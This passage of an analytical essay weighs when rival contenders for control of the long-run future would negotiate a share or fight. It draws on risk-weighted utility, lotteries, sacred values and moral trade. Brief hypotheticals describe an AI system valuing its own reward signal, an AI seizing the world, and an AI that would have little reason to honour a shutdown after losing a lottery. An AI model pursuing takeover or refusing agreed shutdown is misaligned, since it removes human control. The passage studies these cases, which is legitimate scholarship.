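MacAskill also mentions ways even an undiscounted utilitarian might have diminishing returns to resources. For example, they might aim to maximise the chance of creating infinite value. A civilisation would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would raise that chance by less. He leaves the question open, and notes that if infinite value turned out to be possible, utilitarians might want as much of it as they could get.

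Linear views rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above the certainty of a wonderful civilisation confined to our solar system. Many people find this fanatical. One response is to put a ceiling on value. This can make a contender keen to settle, as it did for the AI systems with capped values that Forethought considered, but the effect depends on what the ceiling applies to.

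Suppose diminishing returns apply to the value of the universe as a whole. The universe is probably far larger than the part humanity can reach, and it may contain many other civilisations. Everything humans ever do would make only a tiny difference to the total. Even a curve that eventually flattens is almost straight over such a small range, so MacAskill concludes that this view is linear for practical purposes.

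A curve with a ceiling shows how much this matters:

*u*(*s*) = (1 − *e*^(−*as*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*a*))

Here *a* is the size of the prize compared with the scale on which the curve flattens. The following figures are for two such contenders with even odds and no losses from fighting.

| Size of the prize (*a*) | Reservation share of each contender | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 86% |
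| 1 | 38% | 24% |
| 0.001 | 49.99% | 0.025% |

A contender ranks high in the table only if it applies the ceiling to the difference humanity makes, and sets the ceiling low enough for humanity to come near it. MacAskill thinks such views have serious problems. For example, they can favour one option over another that has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some.

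How a view with a ceiling treats bad things also matters. It could subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, or cap the good alone and count the bad separately. MacAskill finds separate counting more natural, and thinks the least implausible version sets no limit on how bad things can get. He points out that if a flourishing solar system is halfway to the ceiling on good, misusing one part in 10^22 of the reachable stars, about one star system, can spoil an otherwise excellent future.

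For a contender that considers its rival's projects bad, this brings back the tie. Almost any share gives it the maximum value it can get from good, which is 1, while each unit its rival holds counts as −*k*, with no limit on the total. Its reservation share is then *p* − (1 − *p*)/*k*. But if one star's worth of harm weighs as much as half of all the good it could ever do, *k* is around 10^21 or more, and the reservation share is practically *p*. The contender gains almost nothing from the deal, even though it gets nearly all the good it wants, because it cares mostly about how much its rival holds.

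Being unsure which view is right may not help much either. A contender that gives some credence to both linear and bounded views has to compare the stakes between them. The methods MacAskill considers most plausible assign higher stakes to the unbounded linear view, so that view tends to determine the decision.

### Value and attitude to risk

Linear values make a contender indifferent to risk only if it ranks its options by expected value, as each contender has so far. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak compares two people who would both take $50 over a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather have something for certain than risk ending up with nothing. Standard expected utility theory can explain both choices only by assuming that each further dollar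 means less to them. Buchak thinks this is right for Alice but wrong for Bob, whose reason concerns the gamble as a whole.

Economists often use "risk-averse" for both. In this section it describes only people like Bob, who are cautious about value itself. "Indifferent to risk" means ranking options by expected value, whatever the shape of *u*.

Buchak proposes a rule called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst outcome of a gamble and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting it:

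value = worst + *r*(*p*) × (best − worst)

The function runs from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1 and never falls as the probability rises. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If *r* curves upwards, as *r*(*p*) = *p*² does, good outcomes count for less until they are close to certain, and the person is risk-averse.

For a contender with linear values and *r*(*p*) = *p*², an even chance of everything is worth 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, so it would accept a quarter of the resources instead. With money, the coin flip for $100 is worth $25. More generally, its reservation share is *p*², the same as for a contender with square-root values that is indifferent to risk. Two such contenders with even odds would have half the resources left to bargain over, even though neither has diminishing returns. Linear hatred of the rival makes no difference here either, because *k* cancels out and the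 reservation share is still *r*(*p*).

The two kinds of contender do differ when losing still leaves them something. Suppose the winner would leave the loser a quarter of the resources. An even gamble between a quarter and everything is worth 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.4375 to the linear contender that squares its probabilities, so it would accept a share of about 44%. The contender with square-root values would need at least about 56%.

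With more than two outcomes, the rule starts from the worst outcome and weights each step up by *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. If a contest has a 25% chance of winning everything, a 25% chance of a stalemate that leaves the contender with half, and a 50% chance of losing everything, the step from nothing to half gets the weight *r*(0.5) and the step from half to everything gets *r*(0.25). The total is about 0.16, compared with an expected value of 0.375. Philosophers are still developing the theory, as Easwaran (2026) does in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*.

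Buchak argues, in part, that diminishing returns alone can't explain how people choose. She cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. If someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, and her caution comes only from diminishing returns, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Almost nobody is that cautious. If some of people's everyday caution about money resembles Bob's, it could carry over to a gamble for galaxies even if galaxies have no diminishing returns. Rabin suspected that part of the explanation is that people especially dislike losses, which might not carry over in the same way.

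### Whether such caution is rational

The best-known test case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Imagine 100 lottery tickets, one of which will be drawn.

| Option | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. If *u*($0) = 0, the first choice requires 0.1 × *u*($5 million) to be greater than 0.11 × *u*($1 million), and the second requires it to be smaller. Squaring the probabilities allows both choices if $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million.

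Critics say that nobody should choose this way. A and B give the same result on the last 89 tickets, and so do C and D. According to the sure-thing principle, what two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. Without those 89 tickets, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. Similarly, under the independence axiom, if one option is better than another, mixing each with the same third option in the same proportions should not reverse the ranking.

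Buchak replies that the common part can matter, because it changes the gamble as a whole. In the choice between C and D, it makes a guaranteed million possible. In her view, utilities measure how much someone wants each outcome and probabilities measure how likely it is, but neither determines how much to prioritize a secure minimum over the chance of something better. She thinks rational people can differ on this, just as they can want different things.

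Choices made over time create a harder problem. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak answers the philosopher Briggs, who considers Rhoda, a person with *r*(*p*) = *p*². The tickets above can illustrate the problem. Rhoda prefers D, the sure million. Someone offers her a small bonus if she first learns whether the winning ticket is among the 89. If it isn't, she will face a new choice between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and she will take the gamble. She can foresee this, and she likes C with the bonus less than D without it, so she turns down the offer. Yet if she had accepted it and stuck with the million, she would have been better off than by declining, whichever ticket won.

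Buchak's answer depends on whether a person is a single agent over time or a series of selves who each decide afresh. If Rhoda can make a plan and keep to it, she takes the bonus and keeps the million, and the problem disappears. If each later self decides afresh, today's Rhoda can't choose for tomorrow's, so the better plan was never available to her. She is then like two people who each act sensibly and get a result neither wanted. Buchak concedes that anyone who accepts this second view and still considers the result irrational has to reject her theory. The second view seems fairly realistic for a state or company whose leaders change, so risk-averse contenders of that kind may find it hard to stick to their plans.

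Buchak also answers Richard Pettigrew, who objected that Rhoda's valuations are inaccurate. Suppose one bet pays 100 units if a coin lands heads, and another pays 100 if it lands tails. Rhoda values each bet at 25, while someone who maximises expected utility would value each at 50. However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays nothing, so Rhoda's squared errors add up to 6,250, compared with 5,000 for the expected utility maximiser. Buchak responds that these valuations are for ranking options, not for predicting what they will pay, and that Rhoda cares more about errors in the bad cases. She accepts as a drawback that, on her theory, people are not simply trying to estimate how much each option will turn out to be worth.

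Repetition is another reason to go by averages. Suppose someone with linear values can take either $30 or a coin flip for $100, 100 times in a row. Always taking the $30 gives $3,000. Always flipping gives $5,000 on average, and the chance of ending up with $3,000 or less is below one in 20,000. If Rhoda looked at each flip separately, she would take the $30 every time and almost certainly end up much poorer. If she judged the whole series at once, she would flip. But a contest for the whole future happens only once, so good and bad luck can't even out.

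### Risk aversion and the long-run future

Risk aversion can do more than make a share attractive. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, applies Buchak's rule to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that protect and improve the long-run future. He assumes total utilitarianism and considers four possible futures:

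| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donation that makes extinction slightly less likely is an excellent use of money by expected value, because the long happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. Now suppose *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, which is moderate risk aversion. Someone this risk-averse would take a certain 36 units over an even chance of 100. The long happy future then gets about a fifth as much weight as the miserable one, and Pettigrew finds that a donation to hasten a painless extinction ranks above one to prevent it. He doesn't endorse this ranking. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's moral assumptions, but remains agnostic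 himself. The result could equally be a reason to doubt the rule for risk.

The same thing can happen in a contest. Suppose a linear contender has even odds and counts each unit in its rival's hands as −0.5. By expected value, the contest is worth 0.25, which is better than an empty universe at 0. If the contender squares its probability of winning, the contest is worth −0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = −0.125, so it would prefer the empty universe. A guaranteed half is worth 0.25 under either rule. Risk aversion therefore makes the share clearly better than the contest, but it also gives the contender a reason to destroy everything if no deal is on offer.

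Pettigrew also asks whose attitude to risk should count. He imagines the leader of eight roped climbers who has to choose, without consulting them, between a dangerous route to the summit and a safe descent. All eight care equally about reaching the top and avoiding injury, but three are cautious enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should descend, because someone who exposes others to serious harm should give extra weight to the cautious among them. If he is right, a head of government who is personally indifferent to risk should still be reluctant to stake a population's future on a race, though such leaders may not behave this way in practice.

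The expected value of a long enough future may be undefined. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), Hayden Wilkinson imagines life spreading through space in clusters that the expansion of the universe cuts off from one another. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and the future as a whole may be good or terrible. If clusters reproduce at least as fast as they die out, enormous totals, both good and bad, are likely enough that the average is undefined, because adding up the possibilities in a different order gives a different answer.

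Even a small probability that this model is right leaves every option without an expected value. A contender that adds up value across the future could then not say that an even split is as good as an even gamble, or even that the split is as good as itself. One solution is an attitude to risk that gives less weight to extremes in both directions, by being cautious where outcomes are good and willing to gamble where they are bad. Wilkinson objects that this attitude would be imposed to make the calculation work rather than come from the person choosing. He favours an extension of expected value theory that trims equal portions from the best and worst ends of the range, averages the rest, and takes the limit of that average as the trimmed portions shrink to zero.

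Wilkinson's method keeps indifference to risk in ordinary cases, but it violates independence, so anyone who adopts it can hardly reject Buchak's theory for doing the same. It also complicates the tie between an even split and an even gamble. A linear contender values the two equally for any given size of the future, but concluding that they are worth the same overall requires a principle much like independence. The method also implies that any increase in the chance of a long good future, however small, outweighs any finite benefit in the present. A contender that reasoned this way could treat the immediate damage of a war as negligible if fighting improved its prospects at all.

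### Where a sure share is strictly better

The table again covers cases in which expected values exist. It compares a guaranteed half of the resources with an even chance of getting everything, assuming that fighting costs nothing. "Diminishing value" means *u*(*s*) = √*s*, and "risk-averse" means *r*(*p*) = *p*². The percentages are reservation shares.

| | Indifferent to risk | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
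| Linear value | No strict preference (50%) | Prefers the sure half (25%) |
| Diminishing value | Prefers the sure half (25%) | Prefers the sure half (about 6%) |

As with insurance, a deal can benefit both sides even if only one of them strictly prefers the sure half to the gamble. If both contenders have linear values, the one that is indifferent to risk has a reservation share of 50% and the risk-averse one has a reservation share of 25%, which leaves a quarter of the resources to bargain over.

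When both contenders value resources linearly and are indifferent to risk, the tie between settling and gambling assumes that every unit of resources is equally useful to both and that the contest destroys nothing. Both could do better by settling if each gave up resources that the other could use more effectively, or if fighting would use up or destroy any of their resources.

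## Increasing returns, indivisible prizes and agreed lotteries

A contender with increasing returns prefers an even chance of everything to a guaranteed half. Tomasik imagines an agent that values a happy mind in proportion to the square of its size. If all the matter within reach would make a mind worth 1, half the matter would make one worth only a quarter. This is the *s*² curve from the first table, so the agent's reservation share is about 71% at even odds if nothing is lost by fighting.

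An even split gives two such agents a value of 0.25 each, so both would prefer it to an even contest only if the fighting itself destroyed more than a quarter of the value of victory for each of them. If one agent has a chance *p* of winning, each agent's loss from the fighting must exceed *p*(1 − *p*) of the value of victory before any sure split suits both. That threshold is 9% at odds of 90 to 10, and about 1% at 99 to 1. An agent of this kind with only a 1% chance of winning and nothing to lose by fighting would still hold out for a tenth of all resources, because a tenth squared is a hundredth.

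An agent with increasing returns can still settle with a contender whose value rises with the square root of its share. At even odds, the first needs at least 71% and the second at least 25%, which leaves about 4% to bargain over. But if the agent with increasing returns has less than about a 38% chance of winning, no guaranteed split is acceptable to both. At a 20% chance, for example, it needs 45% and its rival needs 64%, which add up to more than the whole.

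### Who would prefer the gamble

Tomasik thinks agents like this are rare. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* (2024), an essay on LessWrong, gives a general reason. Agents tend to carry out their best projects first, so further resources go to worse ones, which makes most agents "concave" (with diminishing returns) rather than "convex" (with increasing returns). The essay also suggests two ways an AI system might turn out convex. If a system cared only about the size of its own reward signal, each extra bit of memory might double the largest reward it could record. Training that exaggerates small late improvements to keep a system looking for them might also make it convex. The author doesn't know which type is more likely.

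One reader replied that convex agents would keep gambling until nearly all of them had lost everything, so nobody is likely to meet a powerful one. This argument, like Fearon's comparison with compulsive gamblers, offers little reassurance about a single, final contest.

People also often seek risk when they face losses. *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (Lauzier, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites many studies that found this, including some of managers and professional investors. The paper adds that very ambitious people may see every available outcome as a loss. A leader who already thinks of the whole future as rightfully theirs might see a half share as a loss and gamble for the whole.

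### Prizes that resist division

An indivisible prize can make any contender behave as if it had increasing returns, because a half share is worth nothing if only full control has value. Breger (2021) describes many people on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as seeing sovereignty over holy places this way. For the long-run future, the closest equivalent might be a single constitution with rules that apply everywhere, such as a rule on whether anyone may create minds that suffer. Two factions that disagree about such a rule can't both get their way, even if they divide the galaxies between them.

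Fearon argues that side payments and linked issues can make most prizes divisible, and he gives historical examples. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. *Peace Through Side Payments* (2021) models payments in either direction, where one contender either pays its rival to stay out of a contest for a single object or asks for a payment to stay out itself.

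Rivals could even take turns holding a prize they can't divide. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and in principle the candidates could have taken turns as king. Fearon supposes that nobody thought of this because it would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. He concludes that when leaders can't divide a prize, the reason is usually domestic politics. The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), cites later work that offers other explanations for why a prize seems indivisible. Goddard argues that it depends on how leaders justify their claims while bargaining, and Hassner argues that land comes to seem indivisible as a dispute drags on.

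These remedies are harder to use when the prize is the whole future. Any side payment has to come out of the prize. One faction could write the constitution and leave the other most of the galaxies, but this would work only if the other still wanted galaxies under those rules. Taking turns is risky because the first faction to rule could make changes that the second could never reverse.

### Drawing lots instead of fighting

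Fearon reports that Mafia bosses seem to have avoided costly wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Powell turns this into a general argument. Suppose that A and B both want a territory that only one of them can hold. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the territory's value. War is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. Drawing lots with the same odds is worth *p* to A and 1 − *p* to B, so both do better with the draw if war would destroy any of the territory's value.

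Powell credits Fearon with the point that the same argument covers states that like risk. Suppose the damage from an even contest would lower its expected value to Tomasik's agent by 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.4, a guaranteed half 0.25, and a fair draw for everything 0.5. An agent that likes risk therefore does better by drawing lots than by fighting. This holds whatever the shape of the value curve, because the draw offers the same chance of winning without the damage. If fighting does no damage, the draw and the contest are worth the same.

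Lauzier and colleagues show that contenders who all like risk would rather gamble for a fixed prize than keep sure shares of it. If *n* of them each hold an equal share, they would all prefer to roll an *n*-sided die and give everything to the winner. Someone who held 30% would prefer a 30% chance of everything. The only arrangements that they can't all improve on are lotteries in which one of them takes the whole prize.

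A draw can also help when only one contender likes risk. Tomasik's agent, with a 20% chance of winning a fight, could not agree on a sure split with the square-root contender. But they could agree on a draw that gives the agent a 23% chance of winning and leaves its rival with 5% of the resources if the rival loses. Even compared with a fight that destroys nothing, this draw raises the agent's expected value from 0.20 to about 0.21 and its rival's from 0.80 to about 0.82.

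Uncertainty about the size of the prize can replace a lottery. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes two friends, Amicus and Vespasian, who don't know whether they will each get 10 gold pieces or 40. Vespasian, who has increasing returns, agrees to give Amicus money if they are poor, and Amicus agrees to give him the same amount if they are rich. If Amicus values gold by its square root and Vespasian by its square, a payment of 5 pieces makes both better off on average. Nobody knows exactly how many resources the future holds, so a contender with increasing returns could similarly accept a smaller share if resources turn out to be scarce in exchange for a larger share if they turn out to be plentiful.

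In *Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) tested whether people would flip a coin instead of fighting over an indivisible prize. They paired off 180 students to compete for 100 tokens in each round. Both players could spend tokens to improve their chances, but one player's spending counted for more. Some pairs could instead agree to a fair, binding coin flip. In theory, the weaker player should always accept the flip, and the stronger player should accept it only if their advantage is less than about 2.4 to 1.

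At 1.5 to 1, fighting was worth 36 tokens to the stronger player and 16 to the weaker, so both should have preferred the coin, which was worth 50 to each. At 4 to 1, fighting was worth 64 to the stronger player, who should have refused the coin. In the experiment, the coin reduced conflict more between closely matched players, though some still fought. It also reduced conflict at 4 to 1, where the theory predicted that every pair would fight. Kimbrough and colleagues point out that a suitably biased coin would always be better for both sides than fighting. At 4 to 1, any coin that gave the stronger player between a 64% and a 96% chance of winning would have met that condition.

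The students were playing for a few dollars, but states have also used chance to settle disputes. Kimbrough and colleagues describe the oracle at Delphi as a randomising device that Greek city-states obeyed partly because they believed a god spoke through it. In their account, the oracle worked while the cities were roughly equal in power, and lost its political role as Greece became a unified empire.

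### Whether the loser would accept the result

The players in the experiment could not reject the result of the coin flip. Powell argues that states often can, and that this is the real obstacle to settling disputes over indivisible prizes. He compares an agreed lottery to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but is of little use if the loser can still go to court. He therefore treats indivisibility as a form of the commitment problem rather than a separate explanation for war.

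A contender that loses the draw gets nothing by honouring the result, but fighting is still worth *p* − *c* unless the draw has made it weaker. For Tomasik's agent in the example above, fighting would be worth 0.4 and honouring the result would be worth 0. A sure share is easier to enforce, because a contender that holds at least its reservation share gains nothing by fighting as long as the odds and costs stay the same.

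A consolation prize would not solve this problem for two of Tomasik's agents. With even odds and a cost of 0.1, the loser would need 63% of the resources to be willing to stop, and the winner would then rather fight than accept the remaining 37%. The agents would need a way to take away the loser's power to fight, for example by handing over their weapons before the draw to someone who would give them all to the winner.

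*All About Concave and Convex Agents* gives an extreme example, in which an AI system whose utility doubles with each further unit of resources controls the whole world except for one townhouse. The owner has a bomb that would destroy the accessible universe, and will set it off if the system attacks. The system has a 1 in 80 billion chance of taking the house safely. It attacks because success would double its utility 300 billion times, and the bomb goes off. One comment on the essay suggests that the owner should have offered a lottery for the house at slightly better odds, on condition that the system shut down and gave back the world if it lost. The system would have accepted and almost certainly lost. But the same discussion raises the problem that a system that had just lost would have little reason to shut itself down.

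If contenders can agree to a binding lottery, they have a reason to negotiate even when the prize is indivisible or offers increasing returns, as long as each would lose something by fighting. But the lottery divides the chances of control rather than control itself, so one value system can still end up controlling everything, just as after a contest. Someone who favours negotiation because it would leave room for many value systems gains nothing from such a lottery except avoiding the damage of a fight.

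### Sacred values

Some people refuse to trade what they value, whatever they are offered. In the field experiments reported in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All the participants opposed the compromises in the deals. Some, including 46% of the settlers, ruled them out however much their people would benefit. Ginges and colleagues call this group moral absolutists.

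Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank and take in no Palestinian refugees. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third instead had the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which added little in practice because the basic version already ruled out any refugees returning.

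Material benefits softened opposition among participants who were not absolutists, but made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists, cutting the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three quarters and roughly halving the odds that refugees would report joy at a suicide attack. The concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would work.

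This conflicts with the bargaining model used so far, which assumes that adding something a contender wants to an offer can only improve it. A lottery might not help either. Ginges and colleagues did not test one, but an absolutist could well see drawing lots for a holy site as another way of selling it.

In *What Sustains Wars* (2025), Atran argues that people who hold a cause sacred will fight on against terrible odds. He cites the British War Cabinet's decision in May 1940 not to negotiate with Germany, when it expected to rescue only a small part of its army from Dunkirk. He acknowledges another explanation, that no deal with Hitler would have been credible. It is often hard to tell from a refusal to bargain whether a side holds something sacred or distrusts its opponent.

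Other evidence suggests that even disputes over holy places leave room for agreement. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025) reports a 2022 survey of 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis, who ranked possible deals made up of eight components, including access to holy sites, the status of Jerusalem and an independent Palestinian state. On average, both publics preferred 55 of the 256 possible combinations to the status quo. But the method assumes that respondents can trade one component against another, which absolutists say they will not do, and an average can hide a minority willing to fight. The survey also predates the October 7, 2023 attack and the war in Gaza, and Israelis who had been exposed to violence were already less open to compromise.

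Tomasik notes that people seem more willing to trade one sacred value for another than for money. A contender with similar preferences might refuse any number of extra galaxies in exchange for allowing a practice it abhors, but agree to give up something it holds sacred if its rival gave up that practice everywhere.

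## Value systems that want different things

Contenders with linear values can still gain from an agreement if they want different parts of the future. In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists each value a settlement at 60 and a race at 50. Under the settlement, the welfarists remove the animals that matter least to the ecologists and supply some robot animals in their place.

The size of the gain depends on what the ecologists will accept. Tomasik mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was glad to know that predators lived in his woods even if he never saw them, and would have been less satisfied with "robot beasties". If most ecologists agreed with Dennett, the deal would be worth less than 60 to them, and if it were worth less than 50, they would rather race. Tomasik also expects that robot animals would suffer to some degree.

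### An outward-bowed frontier

Picture every possible future as a point on a graph, with its value to the welfarists on one axis and its value to the ecologists on the other. The outer edge of these points, the frontier, shows the most that one side can have for any given amount the other side gets. The expected results of a costless contest lie on the straight line between the two total victories, and the odds determine where. If the frontier bows outward beyond that line, both sides can do better than the contest. Tomasik illustrates this with the curve

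*E* = 100 − *W*²/100

where *W* is the value to the welfarists and *E* the value to the ecologists. The point where both get the same is about 62 each. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, the contest would be worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. On this curve, an agreement could raise the ecologists to 96 without making the welfarists worse off, or raise the welfarists to about 45 without making the ecologists worse off.

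The frontier bows outward because each side can start with the concessions that matter least to it and most to the other. Tomasik calls this diminishing returns to control, though it doesn't require either side to care less about each further unit of the same thing. An ecologist could value the thousandth elephant as much as the first, and the frontier would still bow outward as long as the welfarists cared more about insects than elephants.

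Tomasik expects a curve like this whenever two value systems are not complete opposites, but he notes an exception in a footnote. His paperclip and staple maximisers both want the same metal, so their frontier is a straight line and neither gains from a compromise.

### Stars and planets

Tomasik suggests that even paperclip maximisers could find something to trade. They need planets for iron and carbon, while a rival that wants to simulate flourishing lives mainly needs stars for energy. Suppose both have linear values, and the simulators get 80% of the value of total victory from the stars and 20% from the planets, while the maximisers get the reverse.

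At even odds, the contest gives each side an expected value of 0.5. If the simulators instead take all the stars and the paperclip makers take all the planets, each gets 0.8.

Now suppose the simulators have a 90% chance of winning. They would refuse to give up all the planets, because the stars alone are worth 0.8 to them, less than the 0.9 they expect from fighting. But they could keep all the stars and some of the planets.

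| Outcome | Value to the simulators | Value to the paperclip makers |
|---|---|---|
| Contest at 90/10 odds | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Simulators get all the stars and 50% of the planets | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Simulators get all the stars and 60% of the planets | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Simulators get all the stars and 87.5% of the planets | 0.975 | 0.10 |

Any share of the planets between 50% and 87.5% makes both sides better off. At 60%, the weaker side more than triples its expected value, while the stronger side gains only 0.02.

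The same reasoning works for any odds short of certainty. Each side first gets a fraction of every resource equal to its chance of winning, which linear contenders value exactly as much as a costless contest. At 90/10 odds, the paperclip makers would hold a tenth of the stars and a tenth of the planets. If they trade their stars for another 30% of the planets, they lose 0.02 and gain 0.24, while the simulators gain 0.08 and lose 0.06. Whenever two sides weigh stars against planets differently, some exchange of this kind benefits both.

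The gain can be very small, though. If the weights were 51% and 49% instead of 80% and 20%, specialising at even odds would be worth 0.51 to each side, compared with 0.50 from the gamble. Even a slight loss from negotiating could cancel that gain.

Sharing would still produce a gain if each side needed both energy and matter, as real projects probably would. Suppose the simulators need four units of stars for every unit of planets, the paperclip makers need the reverse, and the two resources are equally plentiful. If the simulators won everything, they would use all the stars and leave three quarters of the planets idle. By sharing, each side could build 80% of what it would have built after total victory. But if advanced technology could easily turn planets into energy and stars into iron, both sides would want the same raw material, and this source of gain would mostly disappear.

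### Place, time and risk

Forethought lists four differences that could still support trade in a technologically mature society. Groups may want different natural resources, such as rocky planets to live on or especially beautiful regions to preserve. They may care about different places or different times. They may also differ in their attitude to risks that no technology can remove.

Forethought imagines that most people hold common-sense moral views, on which a good enough civilisation in one galaxy achieves most of the possible value, while a smaller group accepts total utilitarianism. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, so each group gets nearly everything it could want. The utilitarians give up only one of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, so they should accept this deal unless their chance of losing a contest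 is less than one in 20 billion.

Part of the gain in this example comes from diminishing returns, because the majority has little use for a second galaxy. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay posted on LessWrong, gives a version in which both sides have linear values. One side cares 100 times as much about everything near Earth as about everything far away, and the other side's priorities are the reverse. Total victory is worth 101 to each. An even split of both regions is worth 50.5, while giving each side its preferred region is worth 100, or 99% of total victory. Even if the second side had a 99% chance of winning, fighting would be worth 99.99 to it, slightly less than the 100 it would get by giving up everything near Earth.

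Differences in patience can work the same way. Suppose one contender counts wellbeing 0.1% less for each year of delay. Over 99% of what it cares about then falls in the first 5,000 years. A contender that values each of the next billion years equally could let the impatient contender run everything for those 5,000 years and lose only five millionths of the total, as long as the impatient contender left the resources intact.

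*Stratified Utopia* favors dividing the future by place rather than by time. If people with everyday values ruled for a million years and then handed over control, their descendants would eventually lose their way of life, and every sacred site would pass to someone who wanted to use it for something else. People can care about what happens in the distant future without wanting distant galaxies. A parent might object to the handover even though a contender that discounts the future at a fixed rate would not.

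Contenders with different attitudes to risk can both gain by trading. Nobody may be able to find out in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose 100 galaxies are certainly free and another 100 have an even chance of being all free or all occupied. One contender values the uncertain galaxies by their average, so each is worth half a safe one. The other squares its probabilities, as Rhoda did, so each is worth a quarter of a safe one. If they start with equal halves of both groups, the cautious contender can trade its 50 uncertain galaxies for 20 safe ones. Measured in safe galaxies, and each by its own valuation, the cautious contender's holdings rise from 62.5 to 70 and the other's from 75 to 80.

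All these gains depend on value systems continuing to want different things. *Stratified Utopia* puts the chance at 45% that everyday and more exotic values will still favor different resources when people divide the universe. The difference could disappear if, for example, someone with modest wants told an AI system to make as much money as possible, because the system would then compete for distant galaxies that its owner never cared about. Some religious commitments, however, concern particular places, such as Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges, which no number of galaxies could replace.

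### Moral trade

People can also trade changes in behaviour. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. For example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a lot about animals and somewhat about poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and sees no moral problem with eating meat. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something that matters more to them, and Paul doesn't have to change his mind about animals.

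In his second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Since the two donations would roughly cancel out, they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if each believes their own side spends money twice as well as the other. Each then thinks the two original donations would together do as much good as $500 for their own side, so they should agree if each thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own side.

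Rebecca and Christopher can't both get the gun law they want, and their deal leaves that question unsettled. They gain because they agree about something else. But they have less at stake than contenders for control of the future. If Ord's traders fail to agree, they go on living as before, whereas a contender that fails to agree may lose everything.

Pelc argues in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025) that trade is easiest when people feel strongly about their own "pet issues" and are nearly indifferent to everyone else's. A vegetarian could give up proprietary software for a year in return for an open-source advocate giving up meat. Pelc argues that in an idealised population where everyone had a different pet issue and trading were free, people could do as well as if they all agreed on a single issue. Political polarisation makes this harder because views on religion, vaccines and the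 climate line up with party loyalty. When every issue becomes part of the same dispute, people can offer fewer concessions that matter little to them and a lot to the other side.

Pelc also asked 2,244 Americans whether they would redirect an imaginary $100 political donation to a charity, such as a children's hospital, if someone on the opposite side did the same. About 86% said yes when the donations were to political parties, and 73% when they were to campaigns for or against abortion rights. People with stronger views were less willing. A short explanation of how members of Congress trade votes also made participants less willing, perhaps because it reminded them of what they dislike about political deals. The stakes were far lower than in sharing control of the future, but the answers suggest that most people don't object in principle to making deals with moral opponents.

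### Hybrid goods

Contenders can sometimes satisfy their values with the same resources instead of dividing them. Forethought describes a "hybrid good", a use of resources that two value systems both rate highly. For example, hedonists might want only bliss, while others care mainly about wisdom. They could fill the whole universe with beings that are both very blissful and very wise, instead of each filling half with its own ideal. Forethought calls two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even when the best outcome on one view is nearly worthless on the other.

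Tomasik gives a simpler case, a staple designed so that paperclips fit inside it. The staple maximiser wouldn't normally add any paperclips, but it could offer to add them in exchange for more metal. He also imagines a robotics company that trains its machines with an algorithm that is very effective but makes them suffer. Legislators let the company use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need, rather than banning it or allowing it everywhere.

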